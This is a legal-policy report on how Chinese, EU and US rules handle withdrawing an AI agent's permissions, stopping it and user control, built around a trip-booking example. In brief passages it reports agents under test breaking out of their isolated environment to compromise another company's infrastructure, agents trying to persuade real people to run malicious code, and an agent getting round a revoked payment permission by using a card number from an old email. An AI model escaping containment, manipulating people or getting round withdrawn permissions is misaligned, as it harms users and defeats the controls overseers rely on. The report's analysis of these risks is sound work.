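# Legal regulation of AI agents: withdrawing authorisation, stopping operation and user control

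## What an AI agent is and whom the law can hold responsible

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal by using tools, accounts or devices, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and process invoices, and individuals use them to sort email, shop and arrange travel. A chatbot that gets a fact wrong misinforms its reader, but an agent may act on the error itself, for example by spending money.

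Lawmakers, officials and legal scholars have responded with proposals about who must be able to restrain an agent, and three duties recur in them. Providers, the firms that develop an AI system or offer it to others under their own name, must let people withdraw the permission they gave an agent. Providers must also be able to stop an agent from operating. Users, the people or organisations for whom agents act, must keep reasonable control over those agents. Chinese policy documents set out these duties most explicitly, while European and American law covers parts of them in other ways.

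### From a model's output to a purchase

Most current agents are built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot buy anything itself. If someone asks the model to send an email, it only produces a request to send it. A separate program, which holds the account and which engineers call the harness, carries out the request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) bases much of a legal argument on this fact. The harness can use stored credentials, the passwords and digital keys that open the user's accounts, and it applies any permission rules the provider and the user have set.

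For example, a traveller gives an agent access to her email, calendar and payment account and tells it to book a trip for under 1,000 euros. The program first assembles a text for the model from her instruction, the provider's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a request to read the calendar. The program checks the request against its permission rules, reads the calendar with the stored key, adds the entries to the text and calls the model again. The model then returns a request to search for flights on the free dates. The cycle repeats for fares, hotel prices and payment until the model reports that the trip is booked, the program reaches a cap on the number of rounds, or somebody interrupts. Without a cap, an agent can use up its budget long before anyone notices an error. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) compared coding assistants,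 general-purpose assistants and other agent programs for the United Nations University and found such a cap in every harness reviewed.

Nobody writes down an agent's sequence of steps in advance. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent filing receipts from a business trip. When the expense system flags a hotel charge above the nightly limit, the agent has no record of the limit, so it asks whether it may fetch the company's expense policy and then continues with a changed plan. A conventional automated workflow would have halted or followed a branch that a developer had written for the case. This is awkward for the law because, when the traveller grants her permission, neither she nor the provider can list the actions it will turn out to cover.

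It also matters whether the 1,000-euro limit is enforced outside the model. If the limit exists only in her instruction, it is just part of the text from which the model generates its next request, and the model may misapply it, for example by leaving the hotel's city tax out of the total. If the program or the bank enforces the limit, a payment request for 1,150 euros fails. Anthropic lets users set such rules for each action (always allow, needs approval, block), so an agent can read the calendar freely but must wait for approval before it sends an invitation. Perez concludes more generally that conventional measures, such as revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection, will stop the program because it is conventional software. That holds only as long as the agent cannot get round them. Perez also recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke out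 of their isolated environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company.

A single AI agent may consist of several agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), official guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers agents that work in sequence, under a supervising agent, or side by side. The traveller's agent might assign flights to one sub-agent and hotels to another, giving each some access to her accounts. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems handle such onward delegation poorly.

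The EU AI Act, the European Union's main statute on AI, does not define an agent, as Nannini, Smith and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), whereas Chinese authorities have proposed a definition. The Act still covers agents, because its definition of an "AI system" is wide enough to include them. Nannini and colleagues distinguish agents from other AI systems by five features: they plan, call external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each, change things outside themselves, and adjust to the results. The trip-booking agent has all five. More important for responsibility, EU law regulates the traveller's single product as two objects: a general-purpose AI model, which can do many kinds of task and on which others build, and the AI system built on it. Each carries its own duties, and the two may have different providers.

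### Who can see what, and who can switch off what

One company can fill most of the roles. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent runs on OpenAI's model, inside OpenAI's program, on a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts. Most agents depend on more than one company. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Only the leading AI companies and Chinese developers ran their own models. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* names two firms that build on Claude, the cybersecurity company Trellix and the financial services company Block.

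Suppose the traveller's employer supplies the agent for business trips. The employer bought it from a travel-software firm, which built it on another company's model. At least five parties now have some control over a single booking.

| Party | In the example | What it typically sees | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The company whose model generates the requests | Text going into and out of the model | The model's answers, for this agent or for everyone |
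| Agent provider | The travel-software firm, which runs the program and stores the keys | Each request and its result | The program, and its own use of the keys |
| Deployer | The employer | Its settings, and such logs as the product offers | Staff access and links to company systems |
| User | The traveller | Whatever plan, log or approval request appears on her screen | Permissions she granted, and the run itself if the product has a stop control |
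| Third party | The airline, the hotel, the bank | An order that may look like her own | That order, or its own account with her |

These are the powers in a typical hosted product, and they vary with the design. If the program runs on the traveller's laptop, she can end it herself. If the travel firm runs a downloaded copy of an openly released model, the model's developer cannot see what that copy is doing or switch it off.

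Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that agents widen existing gaps in knowledge between these parties. A model provider has the technical expertise but cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. A deployer knows the setting but not the model. Staufer and colleagues found this split in Breeze, a HubSpot product that businesses use to configure their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying OpenAI model.

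What users can see of an agent's actions, and whether they can stop it, depends on the product. Ten of the 30 agents in the index gave detailed records of their actions, while twelve offered no monitoring of usage or only notified users once they had hit a limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that ran autonomously had none. On some business platforms, a customer could only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues read public material and did not test how the agents behaved, so some agents may have undocumented stop controls, though these would be of little help to users who cannot find them.

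The airline or bank at the other end may not know that it is dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing this by default. Six looked to websites much like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a site could verify where they came from. To withdraw an agent's permission without also shutting out the customer, a bank has to be able to tell the two apart.

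EU law divides its duties among providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The employer in the example is a deployer, but the same traveller booking a family holiday with the same agent is not, and in that case there may be no deployer. Gardhouse and colleagues call the wider difficulty of dividing responsibility among several parties a problem of many hands, and doubt that requiring each provider to inform the next will solve it. They accept that some risks are best dealt with at the model, where one fix spares every downstream developer the same work. This approach suits limits on what a model will produce, but it works badly for payment permissions because the model provider does not hold the traveller's key and cannot give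 it back.

Contracts shift responsibility again. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people they are dealing with an AI system. IMDA advises organisations to agree with their suppliers who is responsible for what, and to check before buying that the product can give each agent a separate identity and log its tool calls.

### Three duties and one half-booked trip

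An authorisation is the permission that sets what an agent may do, with which accounts and data, and for how long. A duty to allow revocation requires the provider to let the user withdraw that permission, whether or not the agent is running. A duty to have a termination function requires the provider to build in, or keep ready, a way to end the agent's operation. The duty of reasonable control falls on the user, who must supervise the agent as well as can fairly be expected of a person in her position. People easily confuse these duties because a worried user wants to withdraw permission, stop the agent and control it all at once.

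Suppose the agent has bought a flight for 620 euros, has just sent the order to pay a hotel 310 euros, and is looking for an airport transfer when the traveller learns that her meeting has been cancelled.

She withdraws the agent's permission to use the payment account. Its next attempt to pay from that account will fail, but the agent will keep running. It can still read her inbox, write to her calendar, email the hotel and reserve a car that needs no deposit. Perez notes that a program that loses access to one tool may retry, substitute another or route the task through a different channel. The agent might, for example, use a card number from an old email instead of the account.

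If she ends the program instead, the search for a transfer stops and no new requests go out, but her permissions remain in place. The key to her payment account still works, so it can be used by anyone who restarts the program, a sub-agent still running on another server, or a thief who has copied it. The hotel payment is a pending action, an instruction that the agent has issued but that has not yet taken effect, and it will go through unless the hotel or the bank intercepts it. The flight stays bought either way. Perez describes six places at which someone can halt a running agent, from the model down to the power supply, and halting it at any of them does not undo completed changes. The EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing certain systems be able to halt them in a "safe state", but it does not define the phrase, and it is unclear whether a flight without a hotel would qualify.

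Supervising an agent does not withdraw its authorisation or stop it. A traveller who approves each payment and reads the log may catch a mistake in time, but she can act on it only if she can revoke the agent's permission or stop the program. It is hard to define how much supervision is reasonable. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval prompts, and it offers a mode in which the user reviews the whole plan before the agent acts. IMDA warns of the same fatigue and advises organisations to require human approval at significant points, such as payments and permanent deletions. Whatever standard a law adopts, a user can supervise only what the product displays, so her ability to fulfil her duty depends partly on the provider.

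A provider could therefore fully meet the termination duty and fail the revocation duty, or the reverse. A public authority can order the stop only if a legislature separately gives it a halt power, which neither duty provides.

### Which texts bind

The texts that contain or propose such duties differ greatly in legal force. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company safety policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service.

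A statute is a law enacted by a legislature. It binds everyone it addresses, but only from the dates set for it, and courts or agencies can penalise breaches. The EU AI Act is binding in every member state. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in June 2026 the EU's legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to its main requirements, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

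A ministry or agency issues an administrative measure under its legal powers. The measure is also binding, but its issuer can usually change it faster than a legislature can change a statute. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other departments issued one such measure on generative AI services in 2023, and regulators can order a service suspended under it. A policy opinion is weaker. Chinese ministries commonly use one to announce what they want and direct officials to work towards it. A firm does not break the law merely by ignoring a policy opinion, but would be wise to treat it as notice of rules to come.

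Technical standards are voluntary in principle, but regulators can give them force. Under the EU AI Act, if a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. Most of those standards were still working drafts when Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, with completion planned for the end of the year. In China, generative AI services are assessed against a standards committee's technical document when their providers file them with the authorities, so the document works much like a rule even though it is not a national standard. Official guidance such as IMDA's has no comparable regulatory backing, and organisations can choose whether to follow it.

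A bill is a proposed law before a legislature, and it binds nobody unless it is enacted. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives put forward in July 2026, would require large developers to maintain the capability to shut their systems down. A scholars' draft is even further from being law. Academics write a complete statute to show legislators what one might contain, but no legislature has to consider it.

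## China's proposed duties and their legal force

China has no statute on AI agents, and the three duties appear in texts of very different legal force. Law professors have drafted the most detailed rules on withdrawing an agent's authorisation. Three government agencies have promised users the final say over their agents, but only in a policy document. The rules on stopping a service are binding, though regulators wrote them with chatbots and AI companions in mind.

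### Drafts by law professors

China has no official AI bill yet. The National People's Congress, its legislature, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, and in May 2026 the State Council, the central government, pledged to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI. Neither had published a draft when Legal 500's lawyers' survey, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, came out in August 2026. In *2026: PRC National People's Congress Gathers Inputs for 2027 AI Law Draft*, Cowhig (2026) expects the legislature to discuss a draft in 2027 and pass it that year or the next. Meanwhile, law faculties have written complete draft statutes of their own.

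The longest-running of these is the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, first published in August 2023 by a team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) describes that version as an unofficial scholars' draft, and later versions have no more legal standing. Version 3.0 appeared on 28 June 2025. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, a summary by its drafters Zhou, Cao and colleagues, states that developers would need a licence for AI activities on a "negative list". The draft also contains a safe harbour from some liability for generative AI, tax incentives for small firms and clauses on the rights of end users. The summary does not mention agents, so it does not show that the draft includes a duty to allow revocation or to have a termination function.

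Its definition of a user does matter for the third duty. Liu and Ma (2025), in *Normative Sources of the Duty of Care of Generative AI Users*, quote the definition as any individual or organisation that uses AI in keeping with its performance and purpose. That covers both the traveller from the earlier example and the employer who supplies her agent, whereas the EU's term "deployer" covers only the employer. Liu and Ma would not treat the two alike. They argue that ordinary users should generally label AI-generated content and check results, and that professional users whose activities carry high risks should also manage those risks, control the quality of input data and maintain the system.

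A rival draft from March 2024, by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law and elsewhere, comes closer to a duty on users. Its Article 7, as translated for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires "AI developers, providers, and users" to adopt the "necessary technical means and management measures" to keep AI products and services safe and reliable. The article does not divide these responsibilities among them. The traveller could set a spending limit and read approval requests, but she has no technical means of making the product reliable, and the article sets no standard for how much is necessary from someone in her position. This general safety duty includes users, but it is far less specific than a duty to keep reasonable control of an agent.

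Zhejiang University's draft AI law deals with agents directly. The university's law school and three research institutes released version 1.0 in October 2026. Scholars interviewed for Caixin's *Zhejiang University's Draft AI Law Comes Out* (2026) said the draft protected users' rights through specific provisions while responding to companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. Version 2.0, released on 7 November, included a set of rules for agents. *Zhejiang University Releases Version 2.0 of Its Draft AI Law* (Yang, 2026) describes these rules in detail, with explanations from Li Wenlong, one of the drafters.

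Under these rules, whoever provides or deploys an agent must let the user specify the task's purpose, what the agent may act on, the scope and duration of its permissions, and whether it may delegate. The agent may not widen its permissions by reinterpreting the task or calling another tool. Actions that can cause serious or nearly irreversible harm, such as transferring money, publishing information, deleting important data or controlling devices, require either human confirmation in proportion to the risk or limits the user has set beforehand.

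The user may pause a task or withdraw authorisation for one that is unfinished. Every firm involved must then promptly prevent further actions within its own control and pass the necessary status information to the others. Li gives the example of a user who cancels a food order before payment. Once the service receives a valid instruction to stop, it may not complete the payment or let a partner's system carry on. Withdrawal does not cancel a contract that already exists, but the service must still tell the user what it has done, what remains undone and which remedies are available.

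In the example of the traveller's half-booked trip, the draft would require the travel-software firm to stop searching for an airport transfer and to notify any sub-agent running on another company's server. The flight would remain booked. The outcome for the 310-euro hotel payment is less clear, because the firm has sent the order but the bank may not have carried it out. It would depend on who still controlled the payment when the traveller withdrew her permission. The draft leaves it to China's Civil Code to determine whether acts done after an authorisation has ended are valid.

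This fully establishes a duty to allow revocation, but only partly establishes a duty to provide a termination function. Yang reports no requirement for providers to build in a way to stop the agent, to test it, or to use it without being asked, for example if the agent malfunctions while its user is asleep. The draft does require precautions against hijacking and abnormal repetition, which would be difficult for a provider to take without some way to stop the agent.

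Yang also does not report any duty on the user to exercise reasonable control. The emphasis is on protecting the user. Li explains that if someone asks for one meal and the agent orders another, the order having come from the user's account does not by itself determine who bears the consequences.

| Draft | Withdrawing authorisation | Ending operation | Control by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model AI Law 3.0 (2025), in the summary by Zhou and colleagues | No mention | No mention | Rights for end users, no mention of a duty |
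| China University of Political Science and Law draft (2024), Article 7, from CSET | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | General safety duty, shared with developers and providers |
| Zhejiang University draft 2.0 (2026), as reported by Yang | User may pause or withdraw, and firms must block further actions | Only as a consequence of pausing or withdrawal | No duty reported; user sets limits or confirms risky actions |

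There may be two further drafts, a version 4.0 of the Model AI Law and a Nanjing University draft of a basic AI law. Cowhig lists both, but the list comes from a ChatGPT answer. This is too little evidence to attribute any duty to either draft, so it is unclear whether the newest Model AI Law combines all three duties.

### The Opinions of May 2026

The government sets out its own position in the Implementation Opinions on the Standardised Application and Innovative Development of Agents. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them on 8 May 2026, jointly with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission. Unlike EU law, the Opinions define an agent. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, an agent is an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously.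 If a system needs all five abilities, a simple tool that stores nothing between runs might fall outside the definition. This exclusion hardly matters while the definition triggers no duties, but it would matter if a statute copied the definition.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, has translated the Opinions in full. Item 6 distinguishes three classes of decision: those reserved to the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take by itself. For example, a traveller might decide whether to travel, authorise each payment, and let the agent choose which airlines to search. This division is only a guess, because the Opinions do not assign any specific decision to a class. They call for clear boundaries but do not specify whether the provider, a standards committee or a regulator should draw them.

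Item 6 also promises that users will keep the right to know about an agent's autonomous actions and the ultimate authority to decide on them. It is unclear how users would exercise this authority, since an agent acting autonomously does not ask first. The promise could mean that users may change in advance what the agent is free to decide, or that they may override it once it has acted, which would require some way of stopping it mid-task. Both readings imply a power to withdraw permission, but the Opinions do not explicitly require revocation or a termination function, and they set no time limit for carrying out a user's decision.

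The passages on security tools, which set aims for research and development, come closest to a termination function. The three agencies want developers to create tools that detect, intervene in, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour by an agent. Elsewhere they ask for stronger interception and blocking, with people and machines reviewing together.

For sensitive sectors and key industries, item 11 says the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's own regulator are to decide where agents may operate, and to apply filing (registration with the authorities), testing and product recalls. Item 11 does not list the sectors, but Geopolitechs expects the strictest treatment for finance, healthcare, government services, the courts, transport, energy and public security. For everyday entertainment and office work, the agencies would rely mostly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules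 and industry self-regulation. The traveller's agent could plausibly fall into either group, because booking a trip is an everyday task but moving money relates to finance.

A recall could force every copy of an agent to stop at once. It is unclear what a software recall would require. The provider might have to disable the agent, restore an earlier version or merely ask users to uninstall it. Item 11 also ties these measures to existing laws, regulations and standards, so a regulator would need a legal basis other than item 11 to order a recall.

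The document focuses more on promoting AI agents than on governing them. Of its 38 numbered items, 19 describe uses the agencies want to encourage, from crop advice to preparing court documents, while ten deal with security and governance.

### The 15 July date

The agencies published the Opinions in May 2026. The text has no commencement date or penalty clause, so it did not become enforceable in July, the month in which some accounts place China's agent rules. Zhao, a lawyer writing for the privacy association IAPP, names AI agents, AI ethics and human-like AI as the subjects of three new regulatory developments that month. The measures that took effect on 15 July were a separate instrument on human-like AI services. Five agencies had issued them on 10 April, according to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of how users responded to the change.

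ByteDance and Alibaba probably added to the confusion when their AI assistants, Doubao and Qwen, announced that they would close their "AI agent" functions on the same day (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*). These functions were what *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) calls human-like custom agents, and some users objected to losing a long-term companion. The Chinese word *zhinengti* covers both customised characters that chat and programs that spend money. The link between the closures and the new measures is partly inference. Doubao spoke only of a product adjustment, and an industry observer told Ma and Zhang that the companies might also be cutting back a business with limited commercial prospects.

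### Binding duties to stop a service

The human-like AI measures are binding, but they cover only services that provide continuous emotional interaction by imitating a person's character and way of communicating. Legal 500 notes that they exclude practical services without this interaction, such as automated customer service and learning assistants. They therefore do not cover an agent that only books trips.

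Within that scope, providers have duties to stop their services. Under Article 19, a provider must promptly end the service when the user asks to leave. Under Article 24, which Perez quotes, a provider that discovers a major security threat must respond with measures such as "limiting functions or stopping the provision of services to users", and must keep records. Article 25 requires app stores to refuse, suspend or delist an offending app. Perez does not count Article 25 as a duty to stop a system, because it affects the app's availability in stores but not the model or the service. Article 30 provides for fines of up to 200,000 yuan.

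Article 19 is the closest thing in binding Chinese law to a user's right to stop an AI system. It makes most sense as protection against an AI companion that coaxes its user to stay, where ending the conversation is enough. If the same rule applied to the traveller's agent, it would be unclear whether a request to leave only closed the chat window or also ended background tasks. Either way, the permissions she gave the agent would remain in place. Article 24 does not require a user request, but it applies only once the provider has discovered a threat, and the provider may limit functions instead of stopping the service.

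The July closures are a small-scale example of what happens when regulation prompts companies to end a service. The measures set requirements for notice of termination, copying of data and channels for appeal, but they do not prescribe one procedure for withdrawing a service. *When AI Companions Disappear* records that platforms differed in which functions they removed, how much warning they gave, and whether users could still reach or export their conversation histories. Doubao gave its users until 15 October before permanently deleting the data. Withdrawing an agent would raise the same questions about notice and records, and also the question of what to do with pending actions, which hardly arises with a chat companion.

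The 2023 measures on generative AI services have a wider scope. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, they took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in China. This will usually include agents built on a language model and sold to consumers. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it. If the provider finds that a user is breaking the law with the service, it must act against that user, for example by restricting functions or suspending or ending the service. Article 21 lets the authorities order a suspension when a provider refuses to correct a breach or the breach is serious.

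Neither Article 14 nor Article 21 of the 2023 measures gives the user a way to stop an agent. Under Article 14 the provider acts against illegal content and misuse by users, and under Article 21 the state can act against the provider. If the traveller's agent booked the wrong hotel, the measures would do little for her, because the booking is not illegal content, she has not misused the service, and no official has a reason to intervene.

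China's trial measures on AI ethics review, in effect since March 2026, are also binding and apply before an agent reaches the market. They require outside experts to examine certain high-risk research and development. According to Legal 500, this includes highly autonomous decision-making systems used where there are risks to safety or personal health, and controllability is among the principles that reviewers apply. A hospital agent that adjusts drug doses might need this review, but an agent that books travel would not.

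In November 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the most recent official measure, a notice on admitting agent devices to telecommunications networks. CNFOL's commentary *Drawing Boundaries and Setting Rules to Guide AI's Healthy Development* (2026) describes the notice as regulating both the hardware and the AI inside the device, to keep the technology under human control. Network admission gives the ministry considerable leverage, because a phone cannot lawfully be sold in China without the required permit.

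### Standards for agents

Without a new statute, any further detail on these duties will probably come from technical standards. The China Software Industry Association's *Security Requirements for Action of Artificial Intelligence Agent* (2025) was published and took effect on 10 October 2025. It is an association standard, so compliance is voluntary.

National standards bodies have since published GB/Z 185-2026, a series of seven technical documents on connections between agents. The documents cover how agents prove their identity, describe their capabilities and find one another. They do not cover stopping an agent, though reliable identification would help a bank, for example, refuse an agent whose permission has ended.

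TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has gone further into agent security. The law firm MoFo lists a TC260 practice guide on deploying and using agents securely. The committee's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published in September, has an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Huxiu's commentary *An Action-Permit System for Agents Is Taking Shape* (2026) notes that the framework covers these risks from an agent's design to its deactivation. In November, 20 organisations including Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Ant launched a voluntary pact on trust and secure connections between agents, as Science and Technology Daily's *A Self-Discipline Pact for Secure Connections between Agents* (2026) reported.

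None of these documents binds a company by itself. Some of their content could become binding, since the May Opinions support mandatory standards for healthcare, transport, media and public security. Legal 500 reports that regulators often refer to recommended standards when judging whether a company has complied with the law, so a provider that ignores them takes some risk.

### Deploy first, govern along the way

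Geopolitechs sums up the Chinese approach to agents as "deploy first, govern along the way". One argument for this approach is that the worst dangers are remote. The newsletter reports that many Chinese experts think scenarios in which agents escape control assume unlimited resources and permissions. In practice, people can cap an agent's computing power and credit, restrict its access and shut the system down.

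Another argument is about timing. In an interview for *AI Acts on Its Own Initiative* (Yuan and Zhao, 2026), He Bo, who heads the internet law centre at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invokes the Collingridge dilemma. Nobody can foresee a technology's effects early on, and by the time the effects are plain, the technology is hard to change. China has so far responded by writing narrow rules for one application at a time. The human-like AI measures took effect about three months after they were published, so regulators can move quickly once they have identified a specific harm. He Bo thinks the basic legal framework already exists and the main task is to put it into practice. Delay would also work against the government's target of more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027.

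The argument from hard limits relies on shutdown mechanisms, but no Chinese rule described above requires providers of ordinary agents to build them. Staufer and colleagues found four autonomous agents with no documented way to pause or stop them, so some providers may not build such mechanisms unless required to. Limits on an agent's own accounts also do not restrain the people it deals with. Days before the interview with He Bo appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents under test had contacted real people and tried to persuade them to run malicious code.

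Lawyers mainly criticise gaps in the rules. The Legal 500 survey describes the scattered rules as ill-equipped to deal with users losing control of an agent and with the resulting liability. In *The Complexity of Governing Agents and Its Legal Control* (Caixin, 2026), the legal scholar Ji Weidong calls for prompt legislation specifically on agents. He Bo's interviewers also note problems with liability and with courts applying different standards.

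Providers cannot tell from the May Opinions how quickly a withdrawal must take effect, whether it must reach sub-agents, or what should happen to a payment already in progress. The Zhejiang draft covers the last two points in a few sentences, which suggests that officials could have made the Opinions more specific. On speed, the draft requires only that firms act "promptly". The only deadline Yang reports is 15 working days, for answering a user's request for records.

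Courts may supply some of the missing detail before the legislature does. A recent opinion of the Supreme People's Court makes a provider's liability for software-based generative AI depend on fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. A judge deciding whether a provider was careful enough could treat the May Opinions and the TC260 documents as evidence of what a careful provider does, even though neither binds anyone directly.

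## Which agents European and American statutes reach

European and American statutes hardly mention AI agents, but the EU AI Act applies to nearly all of them. Its main requirements, including the ability to halt a system, apply only to agents meant for certain sensitive uses, and not before December 2027. American state laws are narrower, and none of the four examined here requires anyone to stop a running agent.

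### An agent as an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. It may also adapt after deployment. Nannini and colleagues find that agents meet every element. The trip-booking agent from the earlier example uses an instruction and a calendar to work out which flights to search for, and its requests change the balance of the traveller's payment account. The definition covers the agent whether she approves every step or none, because it allows for varying levels of autonomy.

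Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, was less sure and warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. His doubt seems weak, because the Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions only as examples of outputs. A completed hotel payment does not obviously fit any of these, but it begins as a request that the model generates.

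The European Commission, the EU's executive, had offered only preliminary views at that point, but its position has since become firmer. *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a note by the law firm ECIJA whose translated title renders "agents" as "brokers", reports that the Commission updated its official answers to confirm that the Act fully covers AI agents. The relevant answer, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, first notes that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model. The agent usually adds an interface, and under the Act a model with an interface is a system. Another law firm, Steptoe, reads the Commission's position the same way. The Commission's answers are guidance and do not bind a court.

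The word "agentic" now appears in the Act but has little effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, added a list of codes showing which kinds of AI each independent testing body is qualified to assess. One code covers emerging technologies, "including Agentic AI", but it does not define agents or create duties for them. The list currently covers only biometric systems and AI in regulated products, so these bodies would not assess an AI agent that books travel or handles recruitment.

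### The high-risk test

Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for use in one of the eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment, access to credit and the administration of justice.

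The trip-booking agent meets neither test. Software that books hotels is not a regulated product, and under the amending regulation, AI used solely for user assistance, automation or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Travel is not one of the eight areas in Annex III. However, the annex covers AI intended for monitoring and evaluating workers, so a version of the agent that scored staff on how well they kept to the travel budget might qualify.

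The same employer might use a second agent to read CVs, rank candidates, arrange interviews through a calendar and draft rejection emails. Nannini and colleagues class such agents as high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, but it denies the exemption to any system that profiles people. An agent that only arranged interviews might therefore be exempt, but this one almost certainly would not be, because it ranks candidates.

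The recruitment agent's provider will therefore have to manage risks throughout the agent's life, control the quality of its data, document its design and build in logging. The provider will also have to design the agent so that people can oversee and halt it. The employer, as the deployer, will have its own duties. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may matter just as much to a rejected candidate, since it restricts decisions that a machine makes alone.

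Two agents that share a model and most of their code can still have different legal duties. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent's legal position depends mostly on the field in which it operates, the actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, rather than on its internal design. In their survey of common types, customer-service, coding, sales and research agents mainly trigger the EU AI Act's transparency duties. A customer-service or finance agent becomes high-risk if it contributes to decisions about credit.

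General-purpose assistants are harder to classify, because the same product can book a holiday and sort CVs. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 count a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits the intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the same material shows that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

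This would make the traveller's legal protection depend, oddly, on what else the product can do, although the risk to her money is the same. The high-risk duties do not apply if she books through a travel firm's specialised agent, but they might if she books the same trip through a general assistant marketed for all kinds of office work. If they did, the assistant would need to have a means of halting it.

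A business can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. If the employer reconfigured the travel firm's agent to rank job applicants, the employer would become the provider of a high-risk system and take on a provider's duties. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the travel firm would then have to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and give the employer targeted technical access, and it could be fined for refusing. The travel firm has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious supplier can therefore use much the same wording to keep its own product out of the high-risk class and to avoid having to help a customer who changes it into a high-risk system.

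As long as the trip-booking agent stays outside that class, only a few duties apply. Its provider may not engage in practices the Act prohibits, such as some kinds of manipulation. The travel firm and the employer must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. People who deal directly with the agent, possibly including a hotel receptionist answering its emails, must be able to learn that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. None of these duties gives the traveller a way to withdraw the agent's permission or to stop it.

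### Duties on the model underneath

The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models, whatever anyone builds on them. Among other things, providers must give firms that build on a model information about its capabilities and limits. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers that could spread widely and seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act presumes such risk when training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate other models.

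The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it names four risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control includes people losing the ability to shut a model down. Besides asking a model single questions, providers must test it in realistic combinations with tools, where it takes sequences of actions towards a goal. If the risks are unacceptable, the provider must hold back or withdraw the model, but Perez notes that the provider itself decides whether they are.

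Contrary to what Gardhouse and colleagues write, following the code does not earn a presumption of conformity with the Act, according to the recitals of the amending regulation. The recitals say that such codes grant no presumption, though providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

These duties apply to the models behind both the trip-booking agent and the recruitment agent, but they concern large-scale dangers. A provider that follows the code has to consider whether people could lose control of its model altogether, but not whether a traveller can cancel a hotel payment.

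In the European Union, who supervises an agent depends on whether the same company develops the model and the system built on it. Where one company develops both, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT Agent, the amending regulation generally makes the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of that company as provider. If a travel firm builds an agent on another company's model, a national authority supervises the firm and the Commission supervises the model's developer. A faulty booking could therefore involve two supervisors, neither of which oversees the whole agent.

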